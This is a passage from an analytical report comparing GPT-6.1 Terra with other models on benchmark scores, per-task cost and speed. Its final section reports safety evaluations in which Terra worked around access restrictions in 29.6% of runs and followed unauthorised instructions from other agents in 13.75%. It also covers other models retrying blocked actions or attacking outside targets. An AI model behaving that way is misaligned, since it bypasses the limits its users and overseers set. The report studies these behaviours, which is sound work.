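A lead of two or three points over Sol would also be weak evidence that Terra is better at science, because with so few tasks, chance could account for it. Snorkel AI gives Astra's score as 68.1% ± 3.2, which matches the standard error for 210 independent attempts. But three attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. For a model that scores 58%, the standard error is 3.4 points if all 210 attempts are independent and 5.9 points if the three attempts at each task always end the same way.

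The max setting probably helps Terra in this comparison. In the Artificial Analysis runs that Aleinikov cites, Terra at max effort wrote 130 million output tokens on a broad set of tests, while Sol wrote 67 million. Terra may partly make up for being a weaker model by reasoning for longer. Artificial Analysis also found that Sol scored three points higher at xhigh than at max on a set of coding tests, so comparing each model at its best setting could be less favourable to Terra.

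### The Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines results from several tests into one number, and the firm runs the tests itself. At launch, Terra scored 48 at max effort and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52, according to Aleinikov. The other scores in this table come from the same source or from the gaps that Artificial Analysis reported in September:

| Model | Index score, September and October |
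|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 |
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | 48 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 |

By this measure, Terra is level with the Sol model that OpenAI had replaced a month earlier. It is five points below Astra, although the two are roughly equal on ALE.

The two results don't contradict each other, because the index measures different abilities. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the nine tests in an earlier version, 4.1.1:

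| Ability | Tests |
|---|---|
| Professional work, such as reports and spreadsheets | GDPval-AA |
| Customer service at a bank | τ³-Banking |
| Programming and command-line work | Terminal-Bench, SciCode |
| Expert-level questions and physics problems | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, CritPt |
| Factual knowledge, and not guessing when unsure | AA-Omniscience |
| Reasoning over long documents | AA-LCR |

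By September, the firm was using version 4.3.2 and reporting results on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of office assignments called AA-Briefcase and a document test called GDP.pdf. None of these tests is mainly about operating desktop programs from screenshots, so a model can be good at Terra's main job and still lose points for not knowing enough physics.

The choice of tests affects the gaps between models as well as their scores. On version 4.1.1, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by only 0.3 points (61.2 to 60.9), but on version 4.3.2 it led by about six. On the firm's separate Coding Agent Index, GPT-5.6 Sol went from leading Claude Fable 5 to trailing it. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80 on the index, 2.8 points above Fable 5, but on the version OpenAI cited in September, GPT-5.6 Sol was 2.1 points behind. The re-release of Fable 5 may have contributed to this change.

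Terra's four-point deficit is therefore specific to the version that Artificial Analysis used in October. It also can't be compared with the index scores in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, because by then GPT-6 Astra had risen from 53 to about 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol from 52 to about 55, even though OpenAI hadn't released a new version of either.

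### Where Terra can replace Sol

The main ALE version 1.1 table has no entry for GPT-6.1 Sol. The closest evidence is from GPT-6 Sol, which fully passed 49 of the 152 version 1 tasks (32.2%) in Snorkel AI's ranking, three fewer than Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol is stronger than GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI says it nearly matches Astra at computer use. Terra's ALE score is also close to Astra's, so a test of this size probably can't separate Terra from GPT-6.1 Sol.

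| Test | Kind of work | Terra against GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific analysis, simulation and proofs | Terra ahead at max effort |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks on a computer | Probably close |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | Sol slightly ahead |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software engineering | Sol probably ahead |
| Artificial Analysis index | Knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work | Sol ahead, 52 to 48 |

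The case for choosing Terra over Sol is strongest for work that requires reading images and following a known procedure, such as filling out forms from scanned documents. Terra may also suit scientific data analysis if the user sets it to max effort. Both models default to medium effort, according to Aleinikov, so a developer who switches from Sol to Terra without changing the setting won't be using the effort level at which Terra won.

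The evidence favours Sol for difficult programming and for questions that need broad knowledge. A lead in science doesn't carry over to those jobs, even though both Terminal-Bench tests take place at a command line. A scientific task often has a clear target that an agent can keep working towards, such as a measurement to reproduce. In a large software project, the agent also has to avoid breaking code it hasn't read.

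Terra lets developers turn reasoning off completely, while GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't. That could suit simple, repetitive jobs such as copying a date from one field to another. It would be riskier for anything longer, given how badly GPT-5.6 Luna did on ALE without reasoning.

The newer GPT-6.2 Sol has the same input and output prices as GPT-6.1 Sol and scores two points higher on the November version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis. Terra beat GPT-6.1 Sol on Terminal-Bench-Science, but it may not beat GPT-6.2 Sol.

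## What a task costs

OpenAI's cost claims for Terra mix two quantities: the price of a token and the cost of a whole task. OpenAI's rate card for business customers connects them with a formula:

cost = fresh input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

Fresh input is everything the model reads that OpenAI hasn't cached. Reasoning effort affects the number of tokens, not the prices.

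These are the standard prices per million tokens:

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | $1 | $0.05 | $5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, since 30 July | $2 | $0.20 | $12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (estimate) | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |

The Opus 5.5 input and output prices are calculated from OpenAI's statement that Terra costs one-fourth as much per token. The cached price is estimated from Opus 5.5's total cost on ALE, as explained below.

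Terra's prices are half of GPT-6.1 Sol's in every column. They are a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's for fresh input and output, and a twentieth for cached input.

### Why the cached price matters

An agent rereads the record of its earlier steps on every pass, so most of its input can be cached. Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and each pass adds 2,000 tokens of screenshots, reasoning and actions. After 50 passes the record is only about 108,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2.95 million. If it also writes 300 tokens per pass, the bill at Terra's prices is:

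| | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 108,000 | $0.11 |
| Cached input | 2,842,000 | $0.14 |
| Output | 15,000 | $0.08 |
| Total | | $0.33 |

Without the cached price, the same task would cost about $3.03. The cost grows faster than the number of passes, because the model rereads a longer record on later passes. A task with 100 passes would cost $0.89, nearly three times as much as one with 50.

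GPT-6.1 Sol has the same input and output prices as GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced, but half the cached price. Artificial Analysis found that it cost 31% less per task on the firm's index ($0.72 against $1.05), although it wrote 10% to 30% more output tokens. It may also have needed fewer passes, so the lower cached price may not explain the whole saving.

Developers who use the API pay 25% extra for input when OpenAI first stores it in the cache, which makes Terra's rate for that input $1.25 per million tokens, according to ModelIndex's *GPT-6.1 Terra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Codex doesn't add this charge.

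The other exception is a surcharge on long requests. If a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, the API charges twice the usual price for all of its input and 1.5 times the usual price for its output. A Terra request with 270,000 cached tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about 1.9 cents, while one with 280,000 cached tokens and the same output costs about 3.6 cents. The surcharge doesn't apply to people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has no such surcharge up to a million tokens. Its listed prices are twice Terra's, but Aleinikov calculates that at 400,000 tokens of context the two models cost almost the same per step.

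### The price cut behind "50% lower"

OpenAI says Terra's standard prices are 50% lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's, but compared with the older model's launch prices, Terra's input is 60% cheaper and its output 67% cheaper. CloudPrice, a price comparison website, lists those launch prices as $2.50 for input, $0.25 for cached input and $15 for output.

OpenAI lowered the older model's prices by 20% on 30 July, to $2 for input and $12 for output. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) links the cut to customers' growing interest in price and pressure from cheaper Chinese models. The "50%" saving fits the input price after that cut. The savings are larger for output (58%) and cached input (75%).

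### What models cost on ALE version 1

Snorkel AI's archived version 1 ranking estimates the total cost for most models. Dividing by the 152 tasks gives the cost per task, and dividing by the number of full passes gives the cost of each piece of fully correct work:

| Model | Total | Per task | Per full pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $4,340 | $28.55 | $111 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,340 | $8.82 | $23 |
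| GPT-6 Astra | $1,100 | $7.24 | $21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $772 | $5.08 | $17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $545 | $3.59 | $13 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $318 | $2.09 | $6.49 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, in Claude Code | $91 | $0.60 | $2.03 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $21 | $0.14 | $0.55 |

These are rough figures. For example, Astra's costs for the three tiers add up to $962, less than its $1,100 total, even though the tiers count some tasks twice. GPT-6.1 Terra isn't in this ranking, so its cost has to be worked out from OpenAI's claims.

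The ranking also gives token totals, and input far exceeds output. GPT-5.6 Terra used 1.2 billion input tokens and 5.8 million output tokens, a ratio of about 200 to 1. Judging from the bills, token totals and prices, roughly 96% of the input was cached for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol.

### One-third of GPT-5.6 Terra's cost

At medium effort, OpenAI says, GPT-6.1 Terra costs about one-third as much as GPT-5.6 Terra on ALE. If the price of every token had halved, the new model would have to use about a third fewer tokens:

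⅓ ÷ ½ = ⅔

But cached input makes up most of an agent's tokens, and its price fell by three-quarters. Applying the new prices to the tokens that GPT-5.6 Terra used in the version 1 ranking shows how much the price change alone saves.

This first requires an estimate of how much of the old model's input was cached, which depends on the prices Snorkel AI used. It probably used the launch prices. GPT-5.6 Luna's listed cost of $235 fits its old prices with about 94% of its input cached. At Luna's prices since July, which are about 80% lower, only a fifth of the input could have been cached, far less than for the other OpenAI models. Launch prices also give 94% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which leads to this comparison:

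| | Tokens | At GPT-5.6 Terra's prices since July | At GPT-6.1 Terra's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 70 million | $140 | $70 |
| Cached input | 1,130 million | $226 | $57 |
| Output | 5.8 million | $70 | $29 |
| Total | | $436 | $156 |

If token use doesn't change, the new total is 36% of the old one. GPT-6.1 Terra would need to use only about 7% fewer tokens to bring that down to one-third. Almost all of the saving could therefore come from OpenAI's lower prices rather than from a more efficient model.

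The token totals for GPT-6.1 Terra don't suggest a large drop either. On version 1.1, it wrote 5.5 million output tokens over 122 tasks, or about 45,000 per task. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 38,000 per task on version 1. But the tasks differ and the effort settings may too, so GPT-6.1 Terra may still use fewer tokens when both models run at medium effort.

A price cut saves a customer as much money as better efficiency does, but OpenAI can change its prices at any time. A model that needs fewer tokens would keep that advantage even if prices changed.

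### One-tenth of Astra's price

The comparison with GPT-6 Astra concerns only the price per token. If both models used the same number of tokens and had the same share of their input cached, Terra would cost less than a tenth as much per task as Astra, because Terra's discount on cached input is larger. The saving would be smaller if Terra used more tokens than Astra or had less of its input cached.

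Higher token prices don't always make a task more expensive. GPT-6 Astra's token prices at launch were 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra used a third as many tokens on the firm's coding tests, so the two models cost about the same there.

Snorkel AI's version 1.1 ranking allows a direct comparison of output tokens:

| Model | Output tokens, 122 tasks | Per task | Cost of output per task |
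|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | 5.5 million | 45,000 | $0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.1 million | 42,000 | $2.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.5 million | 176,000 | $3.52 |

Terra's output cost 11% as much as Astra's, even though it was 8% longer. The full saving also depends on input tokens, which usually make up most of the bill but aren't listed in the ranking. If Terra used as many input tokens as Astra did on version 1, its low price for cached input would bring the cost per task down to about a thirteenth of Astra's. If it used as many as GPT-5.6 Terra, which used twice as many as Astra, the cost would be about a seventh.

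The Artificial Analysis index provides independent cost figures, though for different tasks. At max effort, Terra cost $0.40 per task, about an eighth of Astra's $3.26.

On the same index, Terra cost 44% less per task than GPT-6.1 Sol, even though its token prices are half of Sol's. Aleinikov points out that the saving was below 50% because Terra wrote about twice as many tokens. At listed prices, the two models' output cost almost the same, so most of the saving must come from cheaper input.

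Terra's cost advantage over OpenAI's top tier shrank in November. GPT-6.2 Astra has lower token prices, and according to OpenAI it costs less than a third as much as GPT-6 Astra on ALE. Based on the version 1 figures, that would be at most about $2.40 per task, compared with roughly $1 for Terra.

### Nine times cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5

For max effort, OpenAI gives Terra more than three times the token efficiency of Claude Opus 5.5 and a quarter of its price per token, "resulting in a ~9x lower cost per task". But these numbers multiply to more than nine:

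3 × 4 = 12

Rounding can't explain the gap, since "over three times" would push the result above 12. OpenAI doesn't explain it alongside the claim.

A likely reason is that different shares of the two models' input were billed at full price. Opus 5.5 read 4.2 billion tokens and wrote 25.9 million on version 1. At $20 per million tokens, the output cost $518, which leaves $822 of the $1,340 total for input, or about $0.20 per million tokens. That is a twentieth of the estimated $4 input price, the same fraction Anthropic charges for cached input on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Nearly all of Opus 5.5's input must have been cached, unless Snorkel AI's estimate leaves something out.

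Suppose Terra read 1.3 billion tokens and wrote 6.5 million, a little under a third of Opus 5.5's total. The result then depends heavily on caching:

| Share of Terra's input that was cached | Terra's total cost | Opus 5.5's cost compared with Terra's |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $98 | 13.7 times |
| 96% | $147 | 9.1 times |

A fresh token costs 20 times as much as a cached one, so even a 4% share of fresh input raises Terra's bill by about half. The 96% row uses the cached share estimated for other OpenAI models in Codex, and its result almost exactly matches OpenAI's figure. But the token counts for Terra are invented, so the match shows only that the claim can be consistent.

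OpenAI may also have counted only output tokens when it measured efficiency. Opus 5.5 produced 3.9 times as many output tokens as Terra on version 1.1, which is also consistent with "over three times". If Terra saved less on input than on output, the overall saving would again be smaller than the simple product.

The nine-times claim puts Terra's cost on version 1 at about $0.98 per task:

$8.82 ÷ 9 ≈ $0.98

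That is close to the $1.02 per task from applying Terra's prices to GPT-5.6 Terra's tokens. Roughly $1 per task is therefore a reasonable estimate, though OpenAI hasn't published a dollar figure to confirm it.

Some models cost less than Terra but score lower. MiniMax M3.1 Flash cost $0.60 per task on version 1, and its mean score on version 1.1 is 11 to 12 points below Terra's. GPT-6 Luna cost $0.14, about a seventh of Terra's estimated cost, and on version 1 it scored about four points below MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Claude Code. OpenAI compares Terra only with more expensive models, so its comparisons don't show how much a customer could save by accepting weaker results.

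### Entering 1,000 invoices

The invoice job that OpenAI recommends for Terra is much shorter than an ALE task. The following example uses invented but plausible numbers to show how token prices affect the total cost of such work.

Suppose the agent needs 15 passes to enter one invoice into an accounting program. It starts with 6,000 tokens, including the instructions and an image of the invoice. Each later pass adds 1,500 tokens to the record, and the model writes 200 tokens per pass. For each invoice, that comes to 27,000 fresh input tokens, 220,500 cached tokens and 3,000 output tokens. At Terra's prices:

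$0.027 + $0.011 + $0.015 = $0.053

A thousand invoices would cost about $53, or $60 with the API's extra charge for storing input in the cache.

Some entries will be wrong. Suppose that 5% of them are, and that an employee who costs $30 an hour takes six minutes to correct each one. If nothing flags the errors automatically, the employee also has to check every invoice, at one minute each. With the same token use and failure rate for all three models, the costs are:

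| | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $53 | $106 | $641 |
| Checking 1,000 invoices | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Correcting 50 invoices | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Total | $703 | $756 | $1,291 |

Terra's tokens make up less than 8% of the company's total cost for the work. If OpenAI halved Terra's prices again, the company would save only $26. It would save far more with a reliable way to flag the errors, such as a program that compares each entry with the purchase order, because the employee could then skip most of the checking.

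Each percentage point added to the failure rate means ten more corrections, which cost $30. GPT-6.1 Sol's tokens cost $53 more than Terra's, so Sol would be cheaper overall if it got at least 18 more of the 1,000 invoices right. Astra couldn't make up its extra $587 through fewer corrections, because Terra gets only 50 invoices wrong in this example, and correcting them costs $150. But if some errors slipped past the employee and each cost the company $100, for instance through a payment to the wrong supplier, Astra would make up the difference by preventing six of them.

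No published test gives Terra's real failure rate on invoices. A company can measure it by running Terra on a few hundred old invoices whose correct entries it already has.

Most of the token cost may also be avoidable. If the accounting program can accept data directly from other software, Terra only has to read each invoice once and write out the details, and an ordinary script can enter them. At 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per invoice, 1,000 invoices would cost $4.50. ModelIndex lists batch processing, for work that doesn't need an immediate answer, at half the standard price, or $2.25. Operating the program through screenshots costs over ten times as much as reading each invoice once, so it makes sense mainly when the program can't accept data from other software.

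## How fast Terra finishes

OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra completes computer-use tasks over three times faster than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. But on the version 1.1 leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, Terra averaged 61 minutes per task, compared with 39 for Astra.

OpenAI makes the speed claim right after its ALE comparisons, so the claim may be based on ALE, but "computer-use tasks" could also mean OSWorld or a mixture of tests. The effort setting is also unclear, because one of the preceding comparisons uses medium effort and another uses max.

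### What makes up the time

A rough formula for the time an agent needs is:

task time = tokens written ÷ writing speed + passes × (wait for the model + wait for the software)

The wait for the model is the delay before its first token, while the request travels to the server and through any queue, and the model processes the new screenshot. The wait for the software can be a second for a menu to open or twenty minutes for a simulation to run.

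The wait for the model also grows during a long task. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured the delay before the first token with reasoning turned off, for GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models. It fitted this curve to each:

wait = α + βx + γx²

Here x is the input length, α is the fixed delay, β is the steady increase per token, and γ makes each further token add more delay than the one before. The Claude results were close to a straight line, but the two GPT-5.6 curves bent upwards. If GPT-6.1 Terra behaves like its predecessor, a screenshot late in a long job will delay it more than one at the start, although caching should reduce the effect.

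A model can write much faster than another and still finish later. In this invented example, both models wait 2 seconds per pass for the first token and 8 seconds for the software:

| | Fast writer | Slow writer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing speed | 120 tokens a second | 50 tokens a second |
| Passes | 80 | 40 |
| Tokens written | 32,000 | 20,000 |
| Time spent writing | 4.4 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| Waiting for the first token | 2.7 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
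| Waiting for the software | 10.7 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| Total | 17.8 minutes | 13.3 minutes |

The model that writes faster needs twice as many passes because it clicks around more before it finds the right control. Even if it wrote instantly, it would only match the slower writer's finishing time. If it needed 40 passes of the same length, it would finish in about 9 minutes.

### How fast Terra writes

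ModelIndex's *GPT-6.1 Terra API Pricing & Speed* had no measured speed for Terra the day after launch, so the best available guide is the model it replaced, GPT-5.6 Terra. Vercel, a cloud company that passes developers' requests on to many models, lists a median of 179 tokens a second on live traffic for that model's fast mode, with 0.7 seconds to the first token. Fast mode costs twice the standard price. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's fast mode as up to twice the standard speed. If the same holds for GPT-5.6 Terra, its standard speed is at least about 90 tokens a second.

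Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second at max effort in September, and a later reading appears to be 45. If the new Terra writes at 90 tokens a second, it would be 1.7 to 2 times as fast as Astra. That is less than three times as fast, though the new Terra may be faster than the old Terra.

The service a customer pays for can affect speed more than the choice of model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on hardware from the chip company Cerebras at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Those figures imply that Sol's standard speed is roughly 54 tokens a second, about the same as Astra's.

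GPT-6.1 Sol is harder for Terra to beat on speed at max effort. In the Artificial Analysis tests that Aleinikov cites, Terra wrote nearly twice as many tokens as Sol, so it would have to write nearly twice as fast to spend the same time writing, and 5.8 times as fast to spend a third of the time. If GPT-6.1 Sol writes at about the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8 times as fast is over 300 tokens a second. OpenAI's claim therefore probably applies to a lower effort setting, or to computer-use tasks on which Terra writes much less.

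The effort setting greatly affects how long a task takes. Artificial Analysis appears to list Astra at 19.2 minutes per task at max effort and 9.4 minutes at xhigh, with a two-point difference on its index. These times cover only the writing, not the wait for the first token or other overhead. If OpenAI compared Terra at medium effort with Astra at max, the settings alone could account for much of the threefold gap. That comparison would be fair for a customer who wants the same quality of work, since Terra at medium scores close to Astra's best on ALE, but it would mislead someone who already runs Astra at a lower setting.

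### How OpenAI estimates task times

OpenAI explained in July, in the notes to the GPT-5.6 launch post, how it estimates latency. It looks at how its models behave in production, then simulates the time offline, accounting for tool calls and the tokens the model reads and writes. The resulting times are estimates based on logged behaviour and assumed speeds, and OpenAI warns that "real-world results may vary substantially".

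Suppose a log shows 30 passes and 12,000 tokens written. At 100 tokens a second, with 1 second to the first token and 4 seconds for the software on each pass, the estimate is 4.5 minutes. If three requests fail in a real run and the harness waits a minute before each retry, the task takes 7.5 minutes. A simulation that leaves out failed requests is a cleaner way to compare models, since a busy server on the day of the test can't distort it, but it also leaves out time a customer would spend waiting for retries.

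The July simulation used fast API speeds for time but regular prices for cost. The faster service costs more, so customers can't get the speed shown in the charts at the cost shown there. ModelIndex lists GPT-6.1 Terra's fast service at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's standard prices. A customer could therefore switch from Sol's standard service to Terra's fast service without paying more per token.

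Using fast speeds for every model shortens all the estimated times, but the ratio between two models should stay about the same if fast mode speeds both up by the same factor. An "over three times" claim could then still hold at standard speed, although the times themselves would be longer.

OpenAI's notes show that the estimates can be wrong. It ran one cybersecurity test on an internal service that was faster than the public one, then rescaled the times to public speeds. Some of the rescaled times exceeded the test's two-hour and six-hour limits, although every run had stayed within them. OpenAI left out the time chart for another cybersecurity test because it considered the estimates unreliable.

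In September, OpenAI again used latency simulations, this time for GPT-6 Astra. It estimated that Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, about 47% less than GPT-5.6 Sol's roughly 75 minutes, and Astra also scored higher. On Mind2Web, which tests jobs on websites, OpenAI reported that Astra finished tasks 1.9 times faster than Sol. Some of that gain came from the harness, because OpenAI ran Astra with an updated Codex harness and Sol in the existing product.

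OpenAI used this kind of simulation for both earlier launches, so it probably did the same for Terra. If the claim is based on OSWorld and Astra's time on that test hadn't changed, Terra would take about 13 minutes per task.

### What the leaderboard recorded

Snorkel AI lists a total run time for each agent on ALE version 1.1. Terra took 124 hours and 36 minutes for the 122 tasks, and Astra took 80 hours and 12 minutes. Only Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon took longer than Terra. To take a third of Astra's time, Terra would have had to finish in under 27 hours.

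| Agent on version 1.1 | Average time per task | Tokens written per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87 minutes | 176,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 77 minutes | 84,000 |
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | 61 minutes | 45,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39 minutes | 42,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 minutes | 25,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 30 minutes | 70,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reasoning off | 20 minutes | 9,000 |

At 45 to 54 tokens a second, Astra would have spent 13 to 16 minutes of this time writing its 42,000 tokens, leaving at least 24 minutes for everything else. A model that wrote instantly but needed the same passes and software would be less than twice as fast as Astra. To be three times as fast on these tasks, Terra would also have to take fewer steps or choose quicker methods.

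Slow writing can't explain Terra's 61 minutes either, since Terra would have to write only 12 tokens a second to take that long. Even at Astra's slower measured speed, Terra would finish writing in about 17 minutes. The other 44 minutes or so must have been spent waiting for the model to start, running software, or on retries and stalls.

Tasks that can't be done from the command line seem to take much longer. Snorkel AI's archived version 1 ranking includes a separate list that, judging by its pass rates, covers the 105 tasks open to command-line agents. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 28 minutes on those tasks, which implies an average of 89 minutes on the other 47. It wrote about 43,000 more tokens per task on the longer ones, but even at 50 tokens a second, writing them would take only 14 minutes. Most of the extra hour was probably spent on additional passes and slow professional software.

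### Why the leaderboard and OpenAI disagree

Terra's total time is 44 hours and 24 minutes longer than Astra's, and about ten stuck runs out of 122 could account for the whole difference. A run that would normally take 39 minutes but hangs until ALE's five-hour limit adds 4 hours and 21 minutes. At the June rate of 3.8%, only about five runs would reach the limit. Stuck runs raise the average, so the typical Terra task may have been much quicker than the average. A median time, or a count of the runs that reached the limit, would show whether this happened.

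Terra may also take more passes through the loop. On version 1, its predecessor read about twice as many input tokens as Astra, as an agent taking more passes would. Each extra pass costs little at Terra's price for cached input, but the user still has to wait for it.

Server load is another possible cause. The organisers probably ran Terra within about three weeks of its launch, since their table doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, and a newly released model can attract so many requests that its servers slow down. The speeds would also differ if only one of the two models ran in fast mode.

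Neither model's effort setting is given, but a difference in effort is a less likely explanation, because more effort mainly adds tokens and Terra wrote only 8% more than Astra on ALE. On the Artificial Analysis tests at max effort, Terra wrote about twice as many tokens as Astra (130 million against roughly 60 million). Terra may therefore have run below max effort on ALE, in which case a max-effort run could take even longer.

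Both models used Codex, so the choice of harness doesn't explain any difference in their run times, though a Codex update between the two runs might. Harnesses can greatly affect run time. On version 1, Claude Opus 4.7 at high effort took 28 hours in the Droid harness and 124 hours in OpenClaw.

The September speed claim for Astra didn't carry over to ALE either:

| Comparison | OpenAI's claim | Leaderboard run times |
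|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol | 47% less time, on OSWorld 2.0 | 55% more on ALE version 1; 2% more on version 1.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra against GPT-6 Astra | At least 67% less time, on computer-use tasks | 55% more on ALE version 1.1 |

The two mismatches are in the same direction, which suggests that the methods differ and that Terra's slow result isn't just one unlucky run. OpenAI estimates how long a task should take when the service works normally, while the leaderboard total includes time lost to problems during the run. OSWorld tasks also use ordinary desktop programs, where the model's speed probably accounts for more of the time than it does in an ALE task with a long simulation or render.

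The leaderboard times are also rough. Astra's version 1 total is 146 hours, but its times for the three tiers add up to 110 hours, even though the tiers count some tasks twice. This makes the 55% figure for Astra against Sol uncertain. Astra's version 1 and version 1.1 times also differ by more than 60 hours, although the two sets differ by only about 30 tasks.

OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible for short jobs that are mostly reading a screen and clicking, especially at medium effort. For long professional tasks, Astra was faster in the only run times available for both models, so a company shouldn't plan on Terra finishing such work in a third of the time. The half of the claim about GPT-6.1 Sol can't be tested with the leaderboard, because Sol has no entry in the table.

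### When speed matters

In the invoice job from the previous section, the agent makes 15 passes per invoice and writes 200 tokens on each pass. If Terra takes 1 second to produce its first token and then writes 100 tokens a second, and the accounting program takes 5 seconds to respond, each pass takes 8 seconds and each invoice takes 2 minutes.

If fast mode doubled the writing speed, it would save 1 second per pass. An invoice would then take 1 minute and 45 seconds, which is 12.5% less time, at twice the token price. A faster accounting program or a form that needs fewer clicks would save more time.

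A thousand invoices would take about 33 hours on one virtual machine. Ten machines could finish them in under three and a half hours with the same total number of tokens, if the accounting program allows ten sessions at once. For high-volume work, the number of agents that can run in parallel therefore matters more than the speed of each one. An agent's speed is more important when an employee is waiting for one result, such as a form to check before a customer leaves.

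## Whether Terra keeps to its permissions while using a computer

An agent can earn full marks on ALE and still do something its user hadn't allowed. The graders check the finished work, so they catch an unauthorised step only if it changes something they check. For example, an agent entering invoices might find that last month's accounts are closed. If it reopens them without asking, every entry may still be correct, and a grader that only compares entries with a reference will give full credit. An agent that stops to ask would leave the job unfinished and score lower.

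Evidence on permissions therefore has to come from tests of what an agent does during a task. OpenAI published such tests in its system card addendum on launch day. Lee's Korean article about the model, *GPT-6.1 테라* (2026), gives several of the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the addendum extends, explains how the tests work and gives results for earlier models.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-6.1 Terra | Other models |
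|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings, at max effort | Working around a restriction after noticing it | 29.6% | GPT-6 Astra 19%, GPT-5.6 Sol 64% |
| Automatic review, at max effort for GPT-5.6 Sol | Retrying or bypassing a blocked action | None | GPT-6 Astra none, GPT-5.6 Sol 5% |
| Messages from other agents | Following unauthorised instructions | 13.75% | GPT-6.1 Sol 1.25%, GPT-6 Astra none, GPT-5.6 Sol 52% |
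| Simulated Codex work | Behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.045% | GPT-6 Astra 0.063%, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.135% |

The Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol figures date from early September. OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests later that month, so a small gap between Terra and Astra could come from the changes to the tests.

The first three tests put a model in situations designed to provoke failure, and OpenAI ran them without the extra controls its products have. Their percentages don't estimate how often Terra oversteps in ordinary use.

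### Warnings and blocked actions

Wheatley reports that Terra went against restrictions in nearly 30% of simulated runs. This matches Lee's 29.6%, but the figure comes from one test at one effort setting. Each run starts just after the model meets a barrier in a work environment, such as an error message denying it access. The model fails if it notices the barrier and then pursues the task in another way that violates the restriction's purpose.

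The 29.6% is thus a share of the cases where Terra had already met a restriction. If 20 out of 1,000 invoices led to a restriction and Terra behaved as it did in the test, it would work around about six of those restrictions. Six could still be too many if one was a manager's hold on a payment. The test mainly uses low-stakes situations, so it provides little evidence of how Terra would treat a restriction like that.

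Lee gives the rate only for max effort, while Terra's default is medium. With less reasoning, the model might find fewer ways around a barrier, but it might also spend less time considering whether it should use them.

Terra did much better on a test of automatic review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks certain commands and blocks those it considers unsafe. The test starts just after a block. Terra never tried to get around it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying something similar. This doesn't prove that Terra never would. If OpenAI ran the test 300 times, for example, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

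The wording of the restriction may explain much of the difference between 29.6% and zero. Automatic review includes an instruction not to try anything similar, while an ordinary access error shows only that one route is blocked. An experiment on GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggests that explicit limits help. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra acted against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Office work is different, but a company using Terra could reasonably expect the instruction "do not reopen closed accounts" to work better than a locked menu alone.

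Terra's skill at computer security makes these limits more important. According to Lee, OpenAI treats the model as having "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the level at which a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

### Instructions from other agents and from documents

Wheatley also writes that Terra took unauthorised actions in 13.75% of "use cases" after coming across messages from other AI agents. Lee gives the figure as 11 out of 80 test runs, whereas "use cases" suggests customers' real work.

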